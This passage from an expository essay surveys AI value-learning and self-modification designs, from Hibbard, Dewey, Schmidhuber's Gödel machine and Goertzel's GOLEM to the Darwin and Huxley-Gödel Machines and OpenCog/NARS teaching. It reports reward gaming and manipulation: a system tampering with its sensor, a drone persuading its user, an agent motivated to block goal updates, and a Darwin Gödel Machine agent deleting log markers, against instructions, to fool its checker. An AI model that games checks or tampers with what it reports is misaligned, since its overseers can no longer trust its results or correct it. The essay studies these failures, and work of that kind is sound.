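Suppose a system manages the air in a hospital ward, and a sensor scores air quality from 0 to 1. If the system runs the ventilation, air quality reaches 0.7 and the sensor reads 0.7. If it tampers with the sensor instead, the sensor reads 1.0, but the ventilation isn't running and the air gets worse. The system's model assigns a 50% chance to an air quality of 0.3 and a 50% chance to 0.1.

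An agent that takes its utility from the sensor tampers, because it compares a reading of 1.0 from tampering with 0.7 from doing the work. A model-based agent values tampering at 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, so it does the work. The reading of 1.0 doesn't mislead it, because its history includes the tampering and its model predicts how tampering affects the sensor.

Such an agent also loses information if it tampers with its observations. In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable is set randomly to true or false every four steps and stays fixed in between, and the agent scores 1 whenever its last guess matches the variable. An agent that watches the variable is right on three guesses in four and on half of the rest, so it averages 0.875, while an agent that overwrites its own observations averages 0.5.

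Hibbard presented this as a demonstration by example and did not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. He noted that the second reason disappears in a fully predictable world, because an agent that already has a perfect model gains nothing by observing. It would then have no motive to tamper or to keep observing. He did prove that an agent will not choose to rewrite its own utility function, assuming the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program. Ring and Orseau had dropped that assumption when they studied survival.

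### A first agent that only learns

A model of the world doesn't contain good values. Hibbard concluded from the psychology research surveyed in Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that people can't accurately write down their own values. He compared the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than rules written by linguists. But learning values this way would take a very capable learner, which would be dangerous until it had good values.

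Hibbard (2012), in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, tried to avoid this problem with two agents. The first only learns. It receives a long record of people, physical objects and conversations, and reports the program that best explains the record. The record must include actions for the model to be accurate, so other AI systems, which Hibbard calls surrogates, talk to people on the learner's behalf.

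Hibbard proved that the first agent reports its model accurately and does nothing else. The recorded events end before the calculation starts, so no report can change them. The agent also makes no predictions about what people will do with its report, so it has no basis for slanting the report to influence them.

The proof covers the learner as a mathematical object but not the surrogates, which Hibbard simply specifies are safe and have human-level intelligence. His design therefore assumes a solution to the safety problem for human-level machines and uses it to reach one for more intelligent machines. This is a real gain only if safety is much easier to achieve at human level than beyond it.

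### Consulting modelled people

The second agent acts in the world and gets its utility function by questioning the people inside the model. In Hibbard's first version, the agent asked each modelled person, at a future time, to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. He saw that this would repeat the error in his 2001 proposal, because an agent maximizing these ratings could alter people until they rated anything highly.

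In his corrected version, the judges are people as they are when the second agent starts work. To evaluate a possible future, the agent proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It runs its world model forward to that future.
2. It takes its model of each listed person as of now, and lets that modelled person explore the future by sight and sound.
3. The modelled person gives the future a rating between 0 and 1. The agent averages over the different answers the person might give.
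4. It combines everybody's ratings in a way that gives extra weight to improvements for those who are worst off.

Suppose the agent considers a plan that would alter Anna's brain so that she was delighted to live in a bare cell. The future Anna would rate that life at 1.0, but the present Anna rates it at 0.1, and the agent counts only the present Anna's rating. The designers also fix the list of people whose ratings count at the start, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

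The combining rule is an average over the people *d* on the list *D*₀, where *u_d* is a person's rating and *f* is a curve that rises more slowly as ratings get higher:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{d \in D_0} f(u_d)$$

Hibbard did not specify the curve. If it were *f*(*x*) = *x*(3 − *x*)/2, raising someone from 0.2 to 0.4 would add 0.24 to the sum, while raising someone from 0.8 to 1.0 would add only 0.12.

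Hibbard claimed that this agent would not cause human extinction while pursuing another goal, because every sane person rates extinction close to the minimum. The claim holds if the agent's forecasts and its models of people are accurate. An agent that wrongly believes a plan is harmless can still carry it out. Hibbard acknowledged that he could not prove the agent avoids all unintended behaviour, that the modelled people look at a future without living in it, and that real human preferences don't satisfy the axioms behind utility functions.

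Hibbard develops the design at book length in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He describes its utility function as having three arguments, because it judges outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. He discusses building in John Rawls's theory of justice. He also proposes estimating and minimizing the probability of failure, since he considers ethical properties very hard to prove. He concedes that the design is "collectivist and intrusive", contrary to his own somewhat libertarian instincts.

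### Dewey's value learners

Daniel Dewey had taken a different route a year earlier. In *Learning What to Value* (2011) he too rejected plain reinforcement learning. As LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* explains, he proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions *U* and a rule that assigns each one a probability in the light of the agent's history. The value of an action *a* is then

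$$V(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where *h* is a complete history that might follow. The agent judges each future with the probabilities it would hold if that future came about.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver your sandwich to your workplace or your home. Suppose the drone assigns equal probability to each preference. A correct delivery scores 1 at the workplace and 0.8 at your home, which is further away. If the drone waits for your message and obeys it, its expected score is 0.9. But if it can persuade you to write "work", and its rule treats any such message as true, its expected score is 1.0.

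The philosopher Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of manipulation motivated value selection. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes when it arises for some types of agents and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. The drone would also avoid this manipulation if its rule discounted messages that it had caused itself. Yudkowsky's external reference semantics is similar in that it treats a programmer's words as evidence, which tampering would make unreliable.

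Dewey's agent can remain unsure what people value, while Hibbard's replaces that uncertainty with estimated ratings. Hibbard says more about where the values come from, whereas Dewey's agent needs someone to supply its pool of utility functions and its rule for learning. If that rule is bad, the agent will be bad even if it calculates carefully.

### Finding people inside the model

Designers write Hibbard's utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function must refer to. They therefore supply specifications, such as a name, an address and photographs of John Smith, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that matches. Hibbard assumed that algorithms for this matching would exist and did not describe them. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

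Matching the description to the wrong part of the learned model is more dangerous than finding no match. As long as the hospital system doesn't tamper with the sensor, the air and the sensor always have the same score, so a description based on that period fits both. If the system attaches its utility to the sensor, it will tamper for the same reason an ordinary reinforcement learner would. Showing it examples of tampering, labelled as bad, would let it distinguish the air from the sensor.

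*Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a mistake that no labelled example can correct. A system learning what "build a bridge" means might conclude that it means the situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for its training. A trainer could rule that out only by giving one example both a positive and a negative label. The essay suggests having people assess the system's hypotheses directly.

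That would be difficult with the kind of model Hibbard expected. He argued in his book that a future AI's model of society will be far beyond human understanding, and compared understanding it to computing the square root of a billion-digit number in one's head. This, he argued, is why engineers will not be able to design detailed safeguards into the model. For the same reason, they could not easily check whether the agent had found the right John Smith or had understood what his health consists of.

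An agent can also fail because it is mistaken about how the world works. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replied that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than by deluding itself. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. An error about tampering may take longer to notice. Suppose the hospital system has found an action that turns the reading to 1.0, and assigns probability *p* to the action cleaning the air. It values the action at 0.2 + 0.8*p*, which beats honest work once *p* exceeds 0.625. If it takes the action, the high reading may seem to confirm that the air is clean.

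### Whose values, and at what time

The designers compile the first list of people. Everyone's ratings run from 0 to 1, a range Hibbard adopted because he knew of no unambiguous way to put different people's utilities on a common scale. This range gives more influence to people who use extreme numbers. If Anna rates two plans 0.9 and 0.1 while two neighbours rate them 0.45 and 0.55, her preference outweighs theirs combined. She may care much more than they do, or she may just tend to give extreme ratings.

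A fixed list also goes out of date as people die, are born and change their minds. Hibbard thought the agent should periodically relearn everyone's values and update the list, whose current members would decide by consensus who else counts as human. *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, his later comparison with Stuart Russell's book, confirms that the agent relearns its models of people's values, perhaps at every time step.

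Updating an agent's goals makes its motives harder to predict. Its goals are fixed between updates, so it may have a reason to prevent the next update or to keep people's opinions from changing. Hibbard warned that his proof against self-modification doesn't cover this case, because the updates happen whether or not the agent would choose them. His book treats Armstrong's motivated value selection as one case of a wider inconsistency between an agent's utility function and the agent's definition, and proposes self-modeling agents to avoid it.

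### The cost of computing it

Hibbard showed that the first agent's calculation always finishes. The agent could use a program that lists the whole record, and any program longer than that list scores worse, so the agent needs to search only a finite number of programs. But even a 1,000-bit list leaves more than 10³⁰⁰ candidates, and a useful record of human life would be far longer. Practical learning methods would have to use a good model instead of the best one, which brings back the errors described above.

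If the second agent compared 1,000 futures and consulted eight billion modelled people about each, it would need eight trillion simulated interviews, even before averaging over each person's possible answers. It would also have to judge whether to acquire more computing power, although it can't use its present hardware to work out what it would do with better hardware. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposes that the agent learn a model of itself and use that to estimate the benefit. Hibbard's 2012 paper left the search for computationally feasible versions of the two agents to later work.

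## Self-modification that preserves goals in the Gödel machine and GOLEM

Hibbard proved that his agent would not choose to rewrite its own utility function, as long as nothing outside the agent could change its program. A system that keeps rewriting its own code might still lose its goals without choosing to. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), Goertzel called this problem goal drift. An AGI starts with one top-level goal, revises its code, and ends up with different goals because the revisions had consequences it did not intend.

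Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is meant to rewrite itself only when it can prove that the change is worth making. In Goertzel's GOLEM, the part that judges success stays fixed while the other parts change. Both exist only as designs. The self-rewriting programs that researchers have run since 2025 test each change instead of proving anything about it.

### How the Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

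*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs side by side for *T* steps. An ordinary problem solver, which may be mediocre, interacts with the world. A proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it would be beneficial. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

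The machine's goal can be any utility function that somebody can write down formally. A typical one is the total reward *r* it expects from now until the end of its life, given its own state *s* (which includes its code) and the state of its environment:

$$u(s, Env) = E\Big[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\; s, Env\Big]$$

The proof searcher reasons from axioms that the designers write into the initial program. Besides standard mathematics and probability theory, they cover:

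- **The hardware.** These axioms state how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- **Rewards and costs.** In one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain pair of input bits reads "11".
- **The environment.** The designers can assume a lot here, or only that the world follows some computable probability distribution.
- **The initial software.** The machine has a complete description of its own starting code, including the proof searcher.
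- **The utility function.** This is the formula for *u*.

The searcher runs small programs that write proofs, and it gives more time to those with a higher probability under its initial bias, which favours short programs. In the tenth phase of the search, a program with a probability of 1/4 gets up to 256 steps, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 gets one. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a valid rule of inference or recording something the machine has observed about its own memory, so they can't add an invalid step.

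The search succeeds when it proves what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching})$$

The machine then runs the new code, which may overwrite any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the target theorem stops the machine from taking the first improvement it finds. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 unit of reward an hour. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 an hour but would permanently delete the proof searcher, so switching now is worth 2,000. Suppose its axioms also imply that 100 more hours of searching would give it an even chance of finding a rewrite that earns 5 an hour, and that it could otherwise still use the first one. Waiting is then worth 100 + 900 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2) = 3,250. Since this is more than 2,000, the target theorem is false and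 the machine keeps searching.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. If the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting the new code has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce any alternative. This is because the option to keep searching already includes everything the searcher might find later, so a proof that switching is better than searching also proves that it is better than waiting for any of those alternatives.

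The argument needs a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, since consistent axioms can still be false. If the designers describe the world wrongly, the machine may correctly derive that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove, and that in some environments it could never prove a target theorem. He said that people would face the same limits.

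### What the proof protects

Schmidhuber argued that a Gödel machine could not replace its utility function with a bogus one that gives huge rewards for nothing, because it evaluates every rewrite by its present utility function. It may adopt a new function only if it can prove that doing so is better according to the old one.

This prevents goal drift as Goertzel described it, provided the axioms are true and the hardware works as they describe. But the same rule makes a mistaken *u* as hard to correct as the fixed goals of Yudkowsky's traffic system, because the design doesn't treat *u* as evidence of what the programmers meant.

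The design also does not test whether *u* is good. Under the axiom about the input bits, the machine receives a reward whenever they read "11", whatever the cause, which leaves it open to reward hijacking. Schmidhuber mentions tasks in which the best strategy is to trigger a pleasure centre repeatedly, and notes that the machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

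Two of Omohundro's convergent drives also appear in the paper as examples of useful behaviour. A machine with a 100-year life might spend ten years using nearby physical resources to build itself faster hardware. A robot that earns reward in proportion to its lifetime will try to live as long as possible.

The 2003 paper doesn't discuss whether such a machine would be friendly. In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, Schmidhuber said that attempts to ensure that all AIs would be provably friendly seemed doomed. He expected that once someone published a practical recipe that let anyone plug in a utility function, many users would choose goals that conflicted with human ones, and competition for resources would determine which goals prevailed. This prediction about users leaves open whether one careful team could use a Gödel machine safely.

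### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber also addressed the risk that a later rewrite could be destructive. In his design, the machine makes its first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful given all the later ones it leads to. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why such proofs are hard to obtain in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it creates successors that share its essential properties. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a purely logical setting, an agent can trust its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

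Suppose a system that manages a hospital's air takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal theory *T*, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*.

1. The parent can't predict which actions the successor will take. If it could, it would gain little by building something more capable.
2. It does know that the successor will take an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe.
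3. To approve the successor, the parent therefore needs a general principle, which it must prove in *T*: if *T* proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, blocks this. It states that if *T* can prove "if *T* proves this statement, then the statement is true", then *T* can already prove the statement itself.
5. A parent that had the general principle could therefore prove that every action is safe, including pumping carbon monoxide into the wards.

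So if *T* is sound, the parent cannot approve the successor in this way, even though the two reason identically. The parent could check each of the successor's actions itself, but that would defeat the purpose of building something more capable.

One remedy is to give the successor a weaker theory. If the parent uses *T* plus the extra axiom that *T* is trustworthy, it can approve a successor that uses plain *T*. But that successor can approve only something weaker still, so a chain that starts with ten such layers of trust ends after ten generations. Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent, so the chain never has to end, although an agent still can't approve a successor that uses the same theory it does.

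Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed parametric polymorphism. Roughly, the parent proves that things will go well for the next *κ* steps, where *κ* is some unspecified finite number, and requires its successor to prove the same for *κ* − 1 steps. Because *κ* has no fixed value, every generation can use the same theory. But no generation proves that things will go well indefinitely.

An agent can also trust its future versions too easily. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it proves that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits, and the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares regarded the available remedies for both problems as partial.

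The obstacle applies to agents that insist on certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. Schmidhuber had suggested a probabilistic version of his machine because real hardware makes errors, not to avoid this obstacle.

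How much this harms the original Gödel machine depends on the rewrite. Changes whose benefits don't depend on further proofs, such as one that sends the machine to the shop before it closes, aren't a problem. But Schmidhuber also suggested that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. A faster searcher is useful because it finds further rewrites sooner, and those rewrites are improvements only if the machine's proofs are reliable. Schmidhuber could assume this when he proved his theorem about the machine from outside, but the machine can't prove it in general from its own axioms. Löb's theorem may therefore be an obstacle even in this apparently easy case.

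### GOLEM

Goertzel accepted a weaker kind of assurance. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, offers what he calls an informal but careful argument that an AGI could keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. GOLEM stands for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. It is a "meta-architecture" because it can be wrapped around many different kinds of AGI. Its main parts are:

- **The operator** controls what the system does in the world. This is where the underlying AGI goes.
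- **The searcher** looks for better programs.
- **The predictor** estimates what would probably happen if a given program were in charge. Goertzel thought a powerful narrow AI could do this job.
- **The historical repository** stores what the system has done and observed.
- **The goal evaluator** scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal.

Suppose GOLEM controls the ventilation in the hospital. The searcher finds a new operator that would use the fans differently. The predictor uses the stored history to estimate the effect on the wards, and the goal evaluator scores those predicted outcomes. If they score higher than the present operator's, the new operator replaces it. The searcher can improve the predictor and itself in a similar way, but the goal evaluator and the overall arrangement of the parts stay fixed.

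Goals should persist if the initial operator is likely to preserve this arrangement and the goal itself includes preserving it. The evaluator then gives high scores to futures in which the arrangement survives and low scores to the rest. A new operator takes over only if its predicted futures score higher, so the system should reject any operator that seems likely to damage the evaluator. Each accepted operator applies the same standard to the next one. No step requires a proof that the successor's reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle.

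When Goertzel first outlined the idea in 2010, he thought one could very likely prove a theorem of this kind, assuming that the goal evaluator works correctly and that nothing interferes with the hardware, but he didn't attempt the proof. Both assumptions are hard to meet. The evaluator has to score futures unlike anything its designers saw, which is the problem Hibbard and Dewey were trying to solve. The operator itself could interfere with the hardware, since it acts in the world and grows more capable with each replacement.

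The predictor also has to be right about operators that may be more intelligent than it is. If each replacement carried an independent 0.1% chance of a misjudgment that damaged the evaluator, the evaluator would have only about a 37% chance of remaining undamaged after 1,000 replacements. These figures are invented, but they show that a long series of steps can be unsafe even if each step is probably safe.

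Fixing the architecture also has a drawback, because the system can't replace the fixed parts even if it finds something better. Goertzel (2024) looks for a compromise in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, which considers goals about how a system's other goals may change. These metagoals would either hold the other goals steady or let them evolve at a moderated pace. This fits his view that an open-ended intelligence must balance preserving itself against growing into forms that its earlier versions could not have understood. Letting goals evolve gives up some of the protection that GOLEM was meant to provide, because even a slowly changing goal can eventually become one its designers would have rejected.

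### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In May 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI reported a working program that rewrites much of its own code (*Darwin Gödel Machine*). They gave up on requiring proof that a change is beneficial, because in practice nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system. For example, an extra tool for running tests might confuse a programming assistant instead of helping it.

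The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a large pretrained model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent then attempts benchmark tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak agent sometimes leads to a strong one several generations later.

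After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise file editing and choosing the best of several attempts. They also carried over to problems the system had not trained on, with the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scoring 28.9% on Polyglot.

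*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) collects the published comparisons between the system and simplified versions of it. The SWE-bench score reached only 23% without the archive, and 39% when the original agent did all the rewriting. Self-modification therefore helped, but much of the gain came from a good search procedure that the agents could not alter. They could not alter the pretrained model either, so they changed only the software around it.

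Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, monitored the changes, and kept a record of every version so they could trace a modification to its source. They found no harmful behaviour in the agents, but warned that if a benchmark fails to capture a property such as safety, self-improvement could make the problem worse with each generation.

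In a side experiment, the researchers set the system to reduce a fault in the pretrained model, which sometimes claimed to have run a tool when it hadn't and made up the results. They scored each agent with a checker that relied on certain markers in its logs. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker no longer detected the false claims. Another agent made real progress and scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and they saw more gaming of this kind when they didn't hide it.

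This is a small case of what Everitt and colleagues describe as corrupting the observations on which a reward depends. The experiment resembles GOLEM in having a fixed evaluator and a fixed outer loop around a changing agent. The scoring rule did not change, but that didn't help once an agent could change what the rule was applied to. GOLEM's evaluator is supposed to judge predicted states of the world instead of logs, which should make this kind of tampering harder if the predictions are good.

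### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and later systems

Schmidhuber returned to the subject as a co-author of a system intended to come closer to his original. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which first appeared in 2025, argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They therefore rate an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, and estimate its promise as the share of all their test attempts that succeeded:

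$$\text{promise}(a) = \frac{\text{successes in } a\text{'s clade}}{\text{successes} + \text{failures in } a\text{'s clade}}$$

Suppose agent A passes 5 tests out of 10 and its descendants pass 15 out of 50, while agent B passes 4 out of 10 and its descendants pass 41 out of 65. A scores better on its own, but its clade, meaning A and its descendants together, has a success rate of 33%, compared with 60% for B's. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is therefore more likely to build on B.

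On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, this estimate correlated at 0.78 with the best results an agent's descendants later achieved, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure. The system improved an agent from 40% to 56.7% on those tasks, using fewer than half the processor hours that the Darwin Gödel Machine needed to reach 53.3%. The two final scores differ by only two tasks, so the reduction in computing time is more impressive. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%.

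Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's promise could do what a Gödel machine does. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that every test can be repeated under the same conditions, and that proofs use no resources. Schmidhuber's original machine had only one life and could not start over. In a test that can be reset, a disastrous modification wastes an evaluation, but a system acting in a real hospital might do irreversible harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a self-modifying agent may change in unexpected ways, and they kept theirs fully sandboxed.

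*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to generate improvements. In experiments, agents invented ways to keep a lasting memory and track their own performance, and procedures learned on paper reviewing and robotics helped with grading mathematics. The researchers caution that they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which tested how well current AI agents build other agents, gives another reason for caution about the pace, since only 5 of 39 configurations beat the average of the human-built baseline.

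Scoring matters most for preserving goals because, in these systems, it is the only fixed statement of what the designers want. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) presents a method meant to improve agents without relying on benchmark evaluation during the process, and tests the frozen agents afterwards. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents could not modify their evaluation, but Zhang and colleagues note that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to. Schmidhuber's machine could change its evaluation only after proving that the change was good by its old standard, and none of these newer systems has an equivalent rule.

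## Teaching values to an AGI, as Goertzel and Wang propose

Goertzel and Pei Wang want an AGI to learn what matters from people, through lessons, praise and correction, much as a child does. The self-rewriting programs of 2025 and 2026 instead improve against a score that their designers fix in advance. Goertzel and Wang each have a system that could learn from such teaching. Goertzel's OpenCog has explicit goals, and teaching is supposed to give them content. Wang's NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) starts with some goals but lets experience add others that may displace them. Both men doubt that anyone can guarantee a safe AGI, and they offer teaching as a way to make one more likely.

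### A lesson in OpenCog

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes how OpenCog handles goals. The designers supply one or more top goals, and the system derives subgoals from them. A large share of its activity serves these goals, and the rest is spontaneous, though the system can check whether a spontaneous action seems likely to harm its goals. OpenCog stores goals and knowledge together in the Atomspace, a weighted network of concepts that several learning and reasoning processes share.

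In experiments at the time, OpenCog controlled characters in a game world. Their goals came from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation and included keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and having company. For ethical lessons, Goertzel and Pitt planned to give the system an initial bias towards seeking its teacher's approval.

Suppose a teacher wants a character to share its food with hungry characters. One process recalls earlier scenes in which sharing earned praise. Another reasons from the rule the teacher stated, a third reuses a routine for handing food over, and a fourth brings the other character's hunger to the system's attention. Together they estimate how likely each action is to satisfy each goal. With invented numbers, and a weight of 0.6 on approval and 0.4 on energy, the choice looks like this:

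| Situation | Action | Chance of approval | Chance of enough energy | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher present | Share | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Teacher present | Keep the food | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Teacher away | Share | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Teacher away | Keep the food | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 |

The character shares only while the teacher is there. It has learned what the teacher likes, but sharing hasn't become a motive. The designers could add a third goal, that other characters have enough to eat. If sharing raises the chance of that from 0.1 to 0.9, giving the new goal a weight above 0.3 will make the character share even when it is alone.

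OpenCog also has implicit goals, which it stores as habitual patterns of attention and activity. These patterns fade slowly. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that ethical habits learned early would resist being replaced by unethical ones, but bad habits learned early would presumably be just as hard to replace.

They conceded that a system with explicit goals may not pursue them, because other processes may lead it to act differently. They also said they had not chosen the characters' social goals to promote friendliness. They were still studying how the different demands interact, so their account of ethical teaching is still a plan.

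Goertzel's current project is OpenCog Hyperon, which he describes in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) as a much improved version of OpenCog. Hyperon keeps the Atomspace but lets it run across many machines. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) treats CogPrime, the older project's model of the mind, as the historical default, and still has the system refine and manage its goals.

### The same lesson in NARS

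NARS has to manage with limited knowledge and resources, so it is never certain of anything and attaches numbers to each belief that reflect the evidence so far. If *w* is the number of relevant observations and *w*⁺ the number that support the belief, then in a simple setting

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+1}, \qquad e = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5$$

Here *f* is the belief's frequency, *c* is the system's confidence in it, and *e* is the expectation NARS uses to make decisions. If the character has shared once and received praise, its expectation that sharing brings praise is 0.75. After nine successes in ten attempts, the expectation rises to about 0.86 because there is more evidence, even though the success rate has fallen from 100% to 90%.

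Suppose the character starts with the goal of pleasing its teacher. NARS combines that goal with this belief to derive a new goal of sharing. The new goal becomes a separate task that competes with all the others for processor time. Each task's priority decays unless experience renews it, so the original goal can fade while the derived one stays active. The character may keep sharing after the teacher leaves, because the norm has become a motive even though nobody added it to a list of top goals.

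The same mechanism can undermine the lesson. The character may infer that it can share only when somebody is hungry, and derive the goal of keeping others hungry. This goal conflicts with the purpose of sharing, but NARS would detect the conflict only if it had the relevant beliefs and enough time to connect them.

In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Wang accepted this kind of drift as part of being intelligent. He argued that derived goals need not follow logically from the original ones, just as human civilisation doesn't follow logically from human biology.

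### Wang's case for education over design

Wang concluded that an AGI's moral character depends mainly on its education. He considered the design "morally neutral" because its makers can give it any initial goals, and different experiences can lead the same design to very different goals. He compared asking for a design that is guaranteed safe to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.

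He also argued that control over the goals wouldn't be enough. People would have to agree on what the goals should be, which they rarely do. A system with good goals could still cause damage through ignorance when it met something new. Its makers could guarantee its safety by fixing its goals, knowledge and resources, but it would then be an ordinary computer rather than an AGI.

Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals would change with experience, but argued, following Bostrom, that an advanced AGI would protect its final goals, as Yudkowsky's traffic system does. This argument applies to an agent that foresees a change in its goals and judges the change by its current goals. In NARS, goals shift as a by-product of how the system divides its attention, and the system doesn't have to decide to change them. But a more capable version might understand that its goals were drifting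 and derive the goal of stopping the drift. If it did so after a bad lesson, further education might no longer help.

Wang and Muehlhauser also disagreed about what to do first. Wang expected people to learn how to educate AGIs by working with "baby AGIs", so he saw little prospect of solving AGI safety before anyone knew how to build an AGI. Muehlhauser answered that much of the safety work, such as finding out what people want, doesn't require an AGI. He asked whether Wang would also favour research into making bird flu deadlier, on the grounds that more research brings more safety. Wang replied that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to justify asking AGI researchers to slow down.

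A reader who commented on the dialogue drew the opposite conclusion from Wang's premises. If making an AGI safe is like raising a child, and people often do that badly, then perhaps nobody should build an AGI. I think this is a serious problem for Wang, because his argument that guarantees are impossible doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt say much more than Wang about what a good upbringing would involve. Two of their nine proposals concern the design of the AGI itself. They want designers to make it capable of every kind of ethical knowledge that people have, including empathy, habit and explicit reasoning, and to give it a stable hierarchy of goals.

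The second of these departs from the human model on purpose. People drop their goals, pursue several that conflict, and misjudge what they want. Goertzel and Pitt also pointed out that human empathy has roots in infancy and the body, so human motivation copied into a robot that never had parents would not work the same way. They wanted the top goals to include understanding the other top goals better, so that the system could balance conflicting goals instead of swinging between them.

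Three proposals concern the teaching itself. Lessons should suit the AGI's stage of development, because abstract justice means little to a system that hasn't learned to share, and teachers should follow their own rules and explain their praise and blame. The AGI should have close links to what Goertzel and Pitt call the Global Brain, meaning people and computers connected through the internet, so that many people could help to train it. People with opposing views should work out shared values by exploring possible futures together in detail, a method that negotiators used to help end apartheid in South Africa. These values would supply the content of Goertzel's blended volition.

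Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this would be easier to compute than Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but they noted that any one person can block a scheme that requires complete agreement. The scheme would also fail if an AGI took control before people had finished teaching it. Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, argued that mainstream ethical theories are poorly suited to this kind of education because they rely on reasoning from a single point of view, and he proposed an approach built on dialogue.

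The remaining four proposals concern the pace and setting of AGI development. An AGI's early self-improvement should be slow and involve people at every stage. AGIs should be part of communities whose members can correct one that goes wrong, although Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that this won't help if most members share the same flaw. Theories of AGI ethics should advance alongside the software. Finally, serious work should start early, because the same ideas lead to slower progress on slower computers, which leaves more time to think.

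Goertzel and Pitt observed that their advice on self-improvement is almost the opposite of boxing. They wanted the AGI to have constant contact with people while it changed. But if its goals are already bad, this contact gives it more opportunities to manipulate people.

### The AGI Nanny

Their plan depends on ethics keeping up with software, and a careless team elsewhere could ruin it. Goertzel and Pitt therefore considered an AGI Nanny, a limited AGI that would guard the world until people understood how to build something more powerful. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, had already sketched one. It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its makers would program it to:

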